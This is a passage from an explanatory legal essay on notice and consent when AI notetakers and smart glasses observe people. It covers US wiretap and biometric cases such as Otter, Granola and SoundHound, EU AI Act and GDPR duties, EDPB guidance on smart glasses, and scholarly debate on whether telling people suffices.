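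*Ambriz* is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing another motion by Google, against their amended claims. They argued that Google could not derive consent from the policies of the companies that employed the customer service agents, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor*, clarifying that the ability to use the information is enough to make the vendor a third party under the first two clauses, but that the third clause requires actual use. A federal judge in San Diego also chose the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a November 2025 ruling on software that analyses customer calls. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) notes that the judge acknowledged a continuing split among the courts.

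The capability test fits the wording of section 631 better. The second clause prohibits learning what someone said, and the court in *Ribas* did not ask what the listener planned to do with it. The test also suits the position of an observed person such as the builder, who cannot find out what a vendor does with a transcript on its own servers. A rule that depended on that use would often defeat a claim before the builder could obtain any evidence.

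One objection is that this standard could cover nearly everyone, since any company that can read its customers' data is able, in some sense, to misuse it. A transcription service might count as an eavesdropper even if it had promised never to train on customers' calls.

In practice, judges have required more than a theoretical possibility. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, which Illston discusses in *Taylor*, the judge adopted the capability test in 2023 but found that the complaint did not show that Salesforce could use customers' chats for anything except serving its client. The plaintiffs then added details of how Salesforce used the chats to train AI, and in 2024 the judge accepted their claim. The two tests will often give the same result, because plaintiffs usually rely on a privacy policy in which the vendor says it uses customer data to improve its products. They differ when a vendor has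 reserved the right to train on conversations but has not yet trained on them.

A vendor that never receives the conversation might fall outside both tests. If transcription and summarising both run on the manager's laptop, the software is much more like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. The manager would still have to comply with section 632, and so would need the builder's consent if the call was confidential.

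In *Lisota*, the company kept its federal exemption because model training was incidental to its service, but in *Taylor*, under state law, model training was the reason for treating the company as a third party. Farley and Saladrigas therefore expect plaintiffs to prefer to sue where they can add a state claim, such as one under CIPA.

### Otter, whose bot joins the meeting

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* is the first of these cases to produce a detailed ruling on an AI notetaker. It combines four lawsuits filed in August and September 2025. Justin Brewer filed the first, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025). He had no Otter account, but another participant's bot recorded him on a call.

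The plaintiffs allege that Otter's notetaker joins meetings automatically, transcribes them, takes screenshots and creates voiceprints that identify speakers across meetings. They also allege that Otter trains its models on the results. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs object that Otter leaves customers to get everyone else's consent and buries this duty in a privacy policy that few people in a meeting will ever see. Even an Otter user would have to combine two passages to learn that the company could keep conversations for as long as it was training AI.

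Otter argued that it could not be an eavesdropper because it provides a service at the account holder's direction. Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument for now on 13 August 2026. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including machine learning, so they could argue that it was a third party under CIPA. Because they alleged actual use, their claim would seem to satisfy the extension test as well.

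The federal wiretap claim also survived. O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Lee found it plausible that Otter had a tortious purpose, so the account holder's consent did not end the case. Barnes & Thornburg had published doubts about that theory the day before. Lee's decision does not refute those doubts, because Otter can raise the point again once there is evidence of its intent.

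Claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law will also go ahead. Lee dismissed the federal and state computer-hacking claims because, according to O'Connell, the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss that the statutes require. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that they had not adequately alleged unauthorised access. The invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Others had called their conversations "sensitive" with little further detail, and Lee did not think this established a reasonable expectation of privacy. She gave the plaintiffs permission to amend, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

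Lee decided only which claims against Otter could continue, and no customer is a defendant in the case. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth-management firms, therefore overstates the ruling when he tells his readers the court held that all-party consent laws also apply to Otter's customers. His practical warning is sounder, since sections 631 and 632 both give an observed person grounds for suing a user directly.

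The court may eventually decide whether staying in a meeting with a visible bot counts as consent. Otter can argue that people consented if they saw its name in the attendee list and kept talking. The plaintiffs can reply that they could not have learned about voiceprints or training from the name.

### Granola, which nobody else can see

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, which a Florida resident filed in the same court on 30 July 2026, concerns software with no visible bot. The plaintiff alleges that another participant's copy of Granola captured her words on a video call. She quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." She also stresses that Granola's chat message and video watermark are off by default.

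She also objects to Granola training on anonymised data by default. Barnes & Thornburg note that Granola says in its own documents that it cannot extract data from a model after training, and cannot guarantee that it did not use a conversation before the user changed the setting. So for someone in the builder's position, it may be too late even if a sympathetic manager opts out after the call.

These remain allegations. By mid-August, Granola had not answered them on the merits, and an October review of the case, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), reports no ruling on them.

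Granola's hidden design should matter a great deal under California law. Otter can argue that people saw its bot and implicitly agreed, but people can't implicitly agree to software they have no way of noticing. The federal claim is harder because the Granola user consented, so the plaintiff must again prove a criminal or tortious purpose. If she fails, Barnes & Thornburg expects her to have considerable trouble representing a nationwide class, because she would be a Florida resident relying only on California statutes.

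### A warning that leaves out the vendor

The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* alleges that she telephoned a Chipotle restaurant, heard a warning that the call "will be recorded", and then gave her order to SoundHound's voice agent. According to her complaint, SoundHound transcribed the call in real time, collected her name and credit card details, kept them to improve its models, and shared call data with outside contractors. She says the warning did not mention that another company was receiving her words or using them for itself.

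She is suing under sections 631, 632 and 632.7. Callers can consent to recording by continuing after a clear warning, and in *Rojas v. HSBC* (2023) a California appeals court found that implied consent defeated claims over recorded calls. If the Chipotle message was clear enough, it may defeat her claims about recording. But section 631 concerns an outsider who learns what she said, and agreeing that Chipotle may keep a recording is not obviously the same as agreeing that SoundHound may listen and train on it.

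The argument has some force, because a caller who hears "this call will be recorded" will probably imagine a recording that the restaurant might play back if there is a complaint. SoundHound can answer that callers know companies use suppliers, and that a message listing them all would be tedious and contain nothing most people cared about. Bleicher and Landis report no decision on whether the warning was adequate. They suggest that Thompson relied only on state law so that she could stay in California's courts, where plaintiffs may have to prove less about the harm they suffered.

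### Harm in federal court

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. A statute can create a right to sue, but a violation of the statute is not automatically a concrete injury. To decide whether an injury is concrete, courts ask whether it closely resembles a harm that American law has traditionally recognised.

The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* alleged that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, letting its AI analyse their private communications. In July 2026 the court dismissed their complaint because they said that Gemini *could* reach sensitive information but did not identify any personal information that it did reach. The court also refused to let them seek an injunction ordering Google to stop, because they could turn the features off themselves. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs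 have since amended their complaint.

In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit held that software tracking a visitor's movements on a website had caused no concrete injury, because it had collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicted that defendants in AI call cases would now challenge standing first, and that courts would abandon the capability test if they saw no meaningful difference between tracking clicks and transcribing calls.

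Courts have so far distinguished Brewer and Lisota, who could point to particular calls, from Thele's plaintiffs, who described what software was able to do across their accounts. In Brewer's case against Otter, Judge Lee found a plausible injury in recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent. In *Lisota*, Judge Jenkins found standing because she thought secret listening closely resembled *intrusion upon seclusion*, a long-established tort for invading someone's private affairs, but she still dismissed the claim.

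The court in *Thele* refused an injunction because Google's users could change their own settings. That reason would not apply to the builder, who has no control over the manager's software. The builder has a different problem, because people who never learn of a notetaker cannot say which of their conversations it captured.

Patients who sue over AI medical scribes may find it easier to show that the conversation was private. Two such lawsuits are under way in California.

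### Voiceprints in Illinois and monitoring notices in New York

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints, along with fingerprints and scans of the face, hand and eye. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately.

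BIPA's consent requirement is much stricter than wiretap law's. The builder's spoken "yes, that's fine" might settle a claim under CIPA, but neither that nor a host's consent on behalf of everyone in the meeting would satisfy BIPA. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reported a suit in which two plaintiffs alleged that Otter had taken participants' voiceprints without written consent or the required disclosures. Fireflies faces similar suits over its speaker-recognition feature.

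These cases are likely to depend on how the software tells speakers apart. A company that deletes its voice data after each meeting, and keeps no profile that could identify the builder later, can argue that it never made a voiceprint. A federal judge in California refused Meta's request to reject an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

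New York's workplace-monitoring law requires notice but not consent. Since May 2022, section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law has applied to private employers that monitor employees' telephone calls, email or internet use. They must give each new employee written notice and obtain a written or electronic acknowledgement. They must also post the notice where monitored employees can see it. The acknowledgement confirms that the employee received the notice, and the statute gives employees no right to refuse the monitoring. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later offence.

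An employer can comply with a general notice that it may monitor any call or message at any time by any lawful means. The notice need not mention AI, name a vendor or say when monitoring is under way. The law protects only the employer's own staff, so it does not require notice to a customer on the other end of a monitored call.

### One call from New York to California

Suppose the manager works in New York, which has a one-party rule, while the builder and an architect join the video call from California. Without telling anyone, the manager runs an unseen notetaker that sends the audio to its vendor for live transcription. The vendor's standard terms allow it to train on anonymised transcripts.

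Federal law probably permits the recording, because the manager is a participant who agreed to it, and wanting accurate notes is not a tortious purpose. The Californians could try to show that the vendor had a tortious purpose because it planned to exploit their words, a theory Lee found plausible in the Otter case. The ordinary-course exception is a doubtful defence for the vendor, since another company carried the call. The manager's consent also satisfies New York's recording law.

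California's rules may apply even to a person sitting in New York. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California law to brokers in Georgia, another one-party state, who had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia permitted secret recording but did not require it, so the firm could have obeyed both states' laws by announcing the recording. The court would not award damages for past calls, because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law, but it allowed the clients to seek an order against future recording. A New York company would find it harder to defend itself that way now, twenty years after the decision.

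Under section 631, the vendor learned the contents of communications sent from California without the consent of all parties. It would argue that it was only the manager's tool. A court that applied the capability test would probably reject this argument, because the vendor's terms allow training. Switching training off might not change that, since in *Ambriz* it was enough that Google could use the data with its customer's permission. Under the extension test, the Californians would have to allege that the vendor had actually used their words. If the vendor was a third party, the manager might also be liable for helping or employing it.

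Section 632 applies to the manager directly. The builder and the architect saw no bot and heard no warning, so they can say they reasonably expected not to be recorded. If the software deletes the audio and keeps only text, the manager might argue that it never recorded anyone, but the section also prohibits eavesdropping with a device.

Whether section 632.7 applies may depend on how the two Californians joined the call. If the architect dialled in on a mobile telephone, the recording may be unlawful even if the conversation wasn't confidential. The section fits a video call between two laptops less well, because its text refers to telephones.

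The builder's partner, whose telephone call the microphone picked up from the next room, has a weaker claim than either participant. Section 632 requires intent, which California's Supreme Court has interpreted to mean that the person recording either wanted to record a confidential conversation or was substantially certain of doing so. A manager in New York who did not know the partner was there meets neither condition.

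The manager could have avoided all of these California claims from the builder and the architect by telling them who would receive the audio and what the recipient would do with it, and getting both to agree before switching the notetaker on. If only the builder had agreed, the architect's claims would remain.

Illinois's biometric law would probably not apply, because nobody was in Illinois. If the architect had joined from a hotel in Chicago and the software had built a voiceprint, the vendor would have needed the architect's written release, regardless of what anyone had said aloud at the start of the call.

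New York's monitoring law would apply only if the manager's employer used the notetaker to monitor its staff. The employer would then have to give written notice to the manager, but not to the builder or the architect.

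## What must people in Europe be told when AI observes them?

Suppose the builder and the manager both live in Belgium. Two EU laws determine what the builder must be told about the notetaker. The AI Act requires a one-line notice, but only for a small group of observing systems that doesn't include ordinary notetakers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a much longer notice for almost any system that captures an identifiable person, though it often lets the user use the system without that person's agreement.

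### Systems that read emotions or sort people

Article 50(3) of the AI Act applies to organisations that use emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation systems. An *emotion-recognition system* infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. A *biometric-categorisation system* uses biometric data to sort people into groups, for example by age or gender. The Act excludes sorting that is a technically necessary part of another service, as when an online shop's filter shows customers how a hat would look on them.

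The organisation must tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, that it is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to both live analysis and later analysis of a recording. A company that searches last month's calls for angry voices must therefore notify the callers. It is best to do this before each call, because a company that decides afterwards to analyse its recordings has to find and contact the callers.

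The notice can be very short. It doesn't have to explain why the organisation uses the system, or mention that the system also processes the data for other purposes, because the Commission leaves those matters to data-protection law. It can be text, speech or an icon, as long as it is clear and accessible to people with disabilities. The Commission's examples are a pop-up telling players that a computer game will read emotions from their faces, and a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age.

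Most passive AI falls outside Article 50(3). A notetaker that only transcribes and summarises does not infer emotions or sort people into categories. Glasses that film the street do neither, unless their software also analyses faces. Software that recognises the builder by voiceprint identifies a person rather than putting them in a category.

The requirement for biometric data also excludes some emotion analysis. If call-analysis software infers from a customer's tone of voice that "the client seems unhappy", the company has to tell the customer. It apparently doesn't have to if the software infers this from the words in the transcript, because a transcript is not biometric data. The customer gets the same score either way and can't tell which method produced it.

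Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and telling people about a banned use does not make it lawful. A call centre can apparently analyse its customers' tone of voice if it tells them, but not that of its own staff on the same calls. The Act classes all other emotion-recognition systems as high-risk and requires further safeguards for them. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, notes that amendments in force since July have postponed deadlines in the Act, so for now the Act may give callers little beyond the notice.

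The duty to inform does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The European Commission also excludes personal, non-professional use from the Act, so Article 50(3) does not require a man to tell his date that his glasses are guessing her mood.

### What the GDPR adds

The builder therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR. It covers *personal data*, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. That includes the builder's voice, the transcript of their remark and the inaccurate summary of it. The manager's firm is the *controller* because it decides why and how to record the call. The vendor is a *processor* when it handles the recording on the firm's instructions, but if it uses the recording to train its own models, it is a controller for that purpose and has its own duties to the builder. California's extension test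 makes a similar distinction.

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned. At the time of collection, the controller must explain:

- who it is and how to contact it
- why it wants the data and on what legal basis
- who will receive the data, and whether it will send them outside the EU
- how long it will keep them, or how it will decide
- what rights the person has, including the right to complain to a regulator

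European regulators said in 2018 that a promise to keep data "as long as necessary" for legitimate purposes is too vague, so Otter's retention policy would probably not satisfy them.

Article 14 applies when the controller gets the data from somewhere other than the person. It requires much the same information, plus the source and the types of data, but generally gives the controller up to a month to provide it. It makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, discusses this exception in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB accepts that a company copying text from the web to train a model might not have to inform each person individually.

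The difference matters a great deal for passive AI, because the people it observes don't hand over their data. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the transport company Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, over ticket inspectors in Stockholm who had filmed passengers with body cameras. It held that Article 13 applied, because a controller can collect data from people who are merely filmed. Under Article 14, they might learn nothing at the time, which would invite hidden surveillance. The Court allowed the company to put the most important facts on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. By the same reasoning, the manager's firm should tell the builder about the notetaker before it starts, and can link to the details in the meeting chat.

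The firm also needs a legal basis for recording. Article 6 of the GDPR offers six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and *legitimate interests*. A business that uses a notetaker will usually have to choose between consent and legitimate interests. According to the EDPB, the firm can rely on legitimate interests only if it or a third party is pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the person recorded do not outweigh it.

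The firm has a legitimate interest in an accurate record of what the builder agreed to. It is less clear that the AI notetaker is necessary, since the manager could take notes by hand or use software that keeps the audio on the laptop. The balance between the firm's interests and the builder's depends partly on what the builder could reasonably expect, so the firm has a weak case for using a hidden notetaker without consent and a stronger one if it announces the notetaker.

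Under the GDPR, legitimate interests are not enough to justify using sensitive information, such as health data or biometric data used to identify someone. A vendor will generally need the builder's explicit consent to recognise their voice in future meetings.

The builder can use their data rights only if they know about the notetaker. They can then ask for a copy of their data, which the firm must normally provide within a month. If they see that the summary says "supplier will miss March", they can ask the firm to correct it. If the firm relies on legitimate interests, the builder can also object under Article 21, giving reasons that relate to their own situation. The firm must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the builder's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If the firm relies on consent, the builder can withdraw it without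 giving a reason.

### The regulators' statement on smart glasses

The maker of smart glasses has no contact with the strangers its glasses film, whereas a firm that uses a notetaker can speak to the people in its meetings. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, considers who must inform those strangers, though the EDPB calls the statement preliminary. The EDPB worries that glasses can record almost invisibly, and that some have microphones that can pick up background conversations that don't involve the wearer.

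The GDPR often does not apply to the wearer, because its *household exemption* covers an individual's purely personal or household activities. The EDPB gives the examples of sharing a video only with a friend or family member, and using the glasses for personal translation in a private setting. It says the exemption must be read narrowly. The exemption ends when the wearer posts the video on a public social media account, or uses the glasses for professional, official or political purposes. The wearer then becomes a controller and must inform the people in the video.

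It is unclear how narrow the exemption is in public places. The EDPB cites *Ryneš*, a 2014 Court of Justice ruling about a Czech homeowner whose security camera also covered the street. The Court held that the exemption did not apply, even though he had installed the camera after attacks on his house and the footage helped to identify two suspects. Yet the EDPB would exempt a clip that someone films on the street with glasses and shows to one friend. Presumably the difference is that Ryneš's camera filmed the street continuously. If so, the exemption is less likely to cover an always-on recording pendant worn on a train than a tourist's snapshot.

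People film to collect evidence, as Ryneš did. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a study the EDPB commissioned at the suggestion of France's data-protection authority, reports that smart glasses are becoming tools for watching others and gathering proof in everyday life. Bruna, a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre, interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026. Seven used smart glasses, and most of them came from online groups devoted to the devices. Users valued being able to film what they saw without taking out a phone, and a former podiatrist pointed out that spoken descriptions of the surroundings help people with impaired sight.

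The other 15 did not use glasses, and Bruna describes them as caught between resistance and regret. There were too few interviews to show how common any of these attitudes are. The study suggests that the line between personal use and surveillance will be hard to draw, because the same person may film both a concert and a quarrel with a neighbour. The EDPB published the study alongside its statement but says the study does not necessarily reflect the board's official position.

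The wearer's exemption does not cover the companies. The EDPB says the producer of the glasses, or the provider of a linked app or AI service, is a controller when it determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or with others. Its main example is an AI provider that analyses a camera image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question about the surroundings. Such a company "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform those people.

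This position makes sense because if a company could pass its duty on to a wearer covered by the household exemption, nobody would have to inform the stranger. By the same reasoning, a notetaker vendor that used European recordings for its own purposes could hardly meet its duties by leaving users to get everyone's permission, as Otter does.

According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), a commentary that quotes the statement at length, the EDPB doubts that privacy notices are adequate for people on the street, because the manufacturer has no relationship with them. It wants the glasses themselves to make recording obvious, with lights, sounds or spoken commands. It also thinks that a company would struggle to get valid consent from strangers, and that asking after the recording would be too late.

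The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, which poor notice also makes harder to rely on. People who do not know that a camera is on are unlikely to expect a company to train a model on their faces. The EDPB does not rule out legitimate interests, but because people currently have so little warning, it considers the balancing test "particularly difficult" to pass for AI training and for commercial uses beyond the service the wearer requested.

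The statement is not binding, and a court could disagree with it. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement names no manufacturer and has no accompanying public consultation. Still, the EDPB's members are the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so the statement is a good guide to how they would approach a complaint.

Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that the Dutch authority examined six models of camera glasses and, on 19 November, advised consumers to hold off buying any for general use. A week later, Dutch campaigners asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December.

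### A question in a café

Someone wearing smart glasses in an Antwerp café looks out of the window and asks, "What's that building?" The glasses take a picture and send it to the AI provider, which identifies the building and replies. The picture also shows a waiter, two customers at the next table and a child. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data-protection authority (CNPD), explains that answering such questions can involve the camera, the microphone and the wearer's location, so the provider may also receive some of the customers' conversation.

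The wearer probably has no duties to these people under the GDPR, because idle curiosity about a building is a personal activity. This is not certain, because the EDPB limited its example of personal translation to a private context, and a café is open to the public. Even if the GDPR does not apply, national law may. In Germany, for example, secretly recording someone's private speech can be a crime. The EDPB encourages wearers to tell people about the glasses whether or not the GDPR requires it.

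Hamburg's data-protection authority puts more responsibility on the wearer. It took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, examined the companion app's traffic and published a report in September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, the report concludes that wearers, as well as Meta, are legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission. That would be a heavy burden in a café, where a wearer would need permission from people at every table before asking the glasses about a building. The conclusion fits best with the EDPB's position if it applies only to wearers who have lost the household exemption.

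The AI provider, by contrast, chose to analyse images to answer questions, so the EDPB would treat it as a controller for the picture. The GDPR requires it to tell the waiter, the customers and the child who it is, what it is doing with their images, how long it will keep them and how to object. A privacy policy on its website will not reach these people. Realistically, the glasses have to give a signal that people in the café can notice and understand, with the details available to anyone who looks for them.

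The provider must also have a legal basis. Getting consent is impractical, but the provider could argue that the wearer has a legitimate interest in learning what the building is. Its case would be fairly strong if it cropped or blurred the people, deleted the picture after answering and did nothing else with it. If it kept the original for training, the people in the café could reasonably object that answering the question did not require this and that they could not have expected it.

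Small changes to the example alter who is responsible:

| What happens | Who is responsible under the GDPR | What this means for the people in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer asks out of curiosity and the provider answers | The provider, and probably not the wearer | The provider must inform them and have a legal basis |
| The wearer posts the picture on a public account | The wearer as well | The wearer must also inform them and have a legal basis |
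| The wearer is reviewing the café for a newspaper | The newspaper or the wearer, as well as the provider | The same duties apply, though national law may relax them for journalism |
| The provider keeps the picture to train its AI | The provider | It must tell them about the new purpose and justify it separately |
| The glasses answer without sending the picture anywhere | Unclear, and possibly nobody | They may have to rely on other national laws |

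The company that makes the frames is unlikely to be a controller if it only sells the hardware and has no say in how the AI uses the pictures. If it designs the service with the AI provider, the two may be joint controllers. The café's owner decides none of this, but can ban smart glasses on the premises, as the Dutch authority urges venues to do.

The AI Act probably does little for people captured by someone else's AI glasses. Article 50(1) covers only people who interact with the AI, and here that is only the wearer. If the wearer asked whether a waiter looked annoyed, the glasses might be recognising emotions, but someone using them privately has no duty to tell the waiter.

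Suppose the waiter notices the glasses and later asks the provider for a copy of the picture. The provider may not know which of its millions of images shows the waiter. Searching for the waiter's face would mean running facial recognition on everyone else's pictures too. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot identify someone does not have to collect more data just to answer such a request. The waiter can supply the time and place, but the provider may also need to know whose glasses took the picture, and the waiter probably didn't ask for the customer's name.

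### Should AI training have its own rule?

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists the safeguards in the Commission's proposal, including enhanced transparency and an unconditional right to object.

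The governments were slow to accept the new article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text dated 15 April explicitly opposed it. On 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and KIberblick reports that this position includes a version of the article. The article is not yet law, because Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final text with the Commission's help.

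The governments' version omits the unconditional right to object. Soares explains that it refers instead to Article 21, the current rule, which allows a company to continue despite an objection in some circumstances. People would keep the right they have today but would not gain the stronger one that the Commission had offered in return for making the legal basis explicit.

Supporters say the change would mainly make the law clearer. EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, argues that legal uncertainty has led European companies to train their models outside the EU, without helping the people whose data they use. It also says the new article makes no exception for AI, because companies would still have to pass the balancing test. Helen McEntee, Ireland's minister for foreign affairs and trade, told reporters that the governments' position keeps privacy standards high, according to The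 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

When EAIF commented on the Commission's version in March, one of its reassurances was that the right to object would survive. The right does survive in the governments' version, but it is weaker than in the Commission's.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the governments' decision "digital expropriation" and says it creates "massive loopholes". EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, argues in *The Digital Omnibus* that a rule written especially for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable, even if the balancing test formally remains. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, told Soares that people would have to justify their objections while companies carried on training.

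Europe's data-protection authorities doubt that the change is needed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion, the European Data Protection Board had already confirmed that legitimate interests can justify training AI models. If the change goes ahead, the authorities want the Commission to clarify how companies should assess their interests, handle objections and inform people. Further guidance could give the industry much of the certainty it wants, which weakens its argument. The loophole argument also looks somewhat overstated, because companies can already use this legal basis if they pass the test.

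The package could also affect the duty to inform. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft exception to Article 13 that would not apply in employment or dealings with public authorities. A broad exception would matter more to observed people than the new rule on AI training, because it could remove the notice their other rights depend on.

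An unconditional right to object would also help some observed people more than others. The builder, once told about the notetaker, could use it to stop the vendor training on the call, whereas under Article 21 the vendor could try to argue that its interests were compelling. But it would not help the customers in the café unless they knew about the picture. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, raised this problem with Soares, asking, "Do you know that you are filmed?"

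## Is telling people enough, or must they agree?

In New York the manager can usually record the builder without telling them, and in Belgium a firm can sometimes use the notetaker without the builder's agreement if it has told them about it. Neither rule settles whether the manager has treated the builder fairly. Some people think fairness requires only notice, because anyone who dislikes the notetaker can leave or keep quiet, while others think it requires the builder's agreement. Many legal scholars doubt that notice or agreement does much good, and want the law to restrict what companies do with people's data even when those people have agreed. These scholars are mostly thinking of websites and their customers, so their arguments need some adjusting for people who never chose the product.

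### Why notice might be enough

If secret recording is wrong mainly because it is secret, telling people about it fixes the problem. A builder who knows an AI notetaker is on the call can hang up, save a remark about a supplier for later, or decide that an accurate record suits them. People differ in how much they mind being recorded, and notice lets each of them act on their own preference. Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, lists further reasons why officials like notice. It is cheap, easier to enforce than restrictions on data, and less likely to block useful services that don't exist yet.

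Calo, a legal scholar, accepts that written privacy notices mostly fail. He and a colleague abandoned a comparison of long and short privacy policies on a website because nobody clicked on either. But he thinks the critics have considered only one kind of notice. He proposes *visceral notice*, which informs people through what they experience, with little or no text. Digital cameras are silent, so lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that camera phones make a shutter sound. Pedestrians can't hear electric cars coming, so regulators looked into artificial engine noise.

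Shutter and engine sounds warn people who did not choose the product, so they are more relevant to passive AI than most writing on privacy notices. They work because people already recognise them, but an AI notetaker has no familiar sound to restore.

Calo also describes notices that rely on people's instinctive reactions to design. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people answered personal questions more honestly when an online survey looked jokey than when it looked official. He suggests that forms collecting sensitive information should look formal enough to put people on guard. If he is right, a notetaker with a cute name and a cartoon tile is a poor warning even when everyone can see it.

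People might stop noticing any signal they meet every day. Calo thinks signals that people experience directly lose their effect more slowly than messages do, since pedestrians would not start ignoring the sound of engines just because every car had one. He also cites a study in which a picture of eyes made people pay for coffee on the honour system, with the same effect in the ninth week as in the second. Nine weeks of results are weak evidence about a signal that office workers might hear several times a day for years, and Calo acknowledges that people may come to ignore it.

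The builder can learn from a sound that software is recording, but not who will receive the audio. Calo suggests giving the public a simple signal and giving regulators, journalists and campaigners a detailed account on request. Writing the detailed account can do some good even if the builder never reads it. Calo cites the law professor Peter Swire, who found that when American financial institutions had to write privacy notices, many learned for the first time how they shared their customers' data. A firm that had to describe its notetaker would likewise have to find out what the vendor does.

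Calo concludes only that it is too early to give up on notice. Showing that notice is enough would also require showing that people can act on it without serious loss. A builder who hangs up may lose the contract. A builder who stays but says nothing about the supplier protects their privacy by doing their job badly, because the manager will then order steel that may not arrive.

### Why the manager might need a yes

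People who insist on consent think notice without a real choice only announces a decision. If the manager says, "I'm recording this," and the builder can only accept it or hang up, the manager has been polite but has given the builder no say. This view assumes that people have a claim to control who hears and keeps their words, as well as to know about it. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", which can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Silence can't do this, because someone who doesn't object may be content, afraid or distracted.

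Some evidence suggests that people value being asked for its own sake. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested designs for an AI co-host that looks out for problems in a meeting. Participants preferred it to ask them how the meeting was going, even when the researchers told them to assume that it could read their internal states perfectly. One said, "I like retaining agency." This was a design study about reading people's feelings, so it can't show how many people would want a say over transcription. But it suggests that people would still want to be asked even if the software were more accurate.

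Designers disagree about what counts as consent. The *Jarvis* team counts joining the meeting, whereas *Speak for Me* (2026) says that its own agent would need "explicit, recurring consent from all participants present" in any live meeting. The standard is stricter because this agent speaks for a participant and might express a view that the participant hasn't. An ordinary notetaker doesn't do that during the call, though a recap that turns the builder's doubt into a prediction does something similar afterwards.

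*Jarvis* also has a mode in which the agent raises its hand and waits for the group to let it speak, so people can consent to each interruption. Recording has no similar natural pauses for asking consent. The manager can ask at the start, when nobody knows what will come up, or interrupt later when the conversation turns sensitive.

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) describes three defects in consent. Consent is *unwitting* when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, *coerced* when the consequences of refusing are too severe, and *incapacitated* when people are in no position to give valid agreement. Richards and Hartzog do not want to abolish consent, but they trust it most when people have to choose only rarely, can easily picture the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously.

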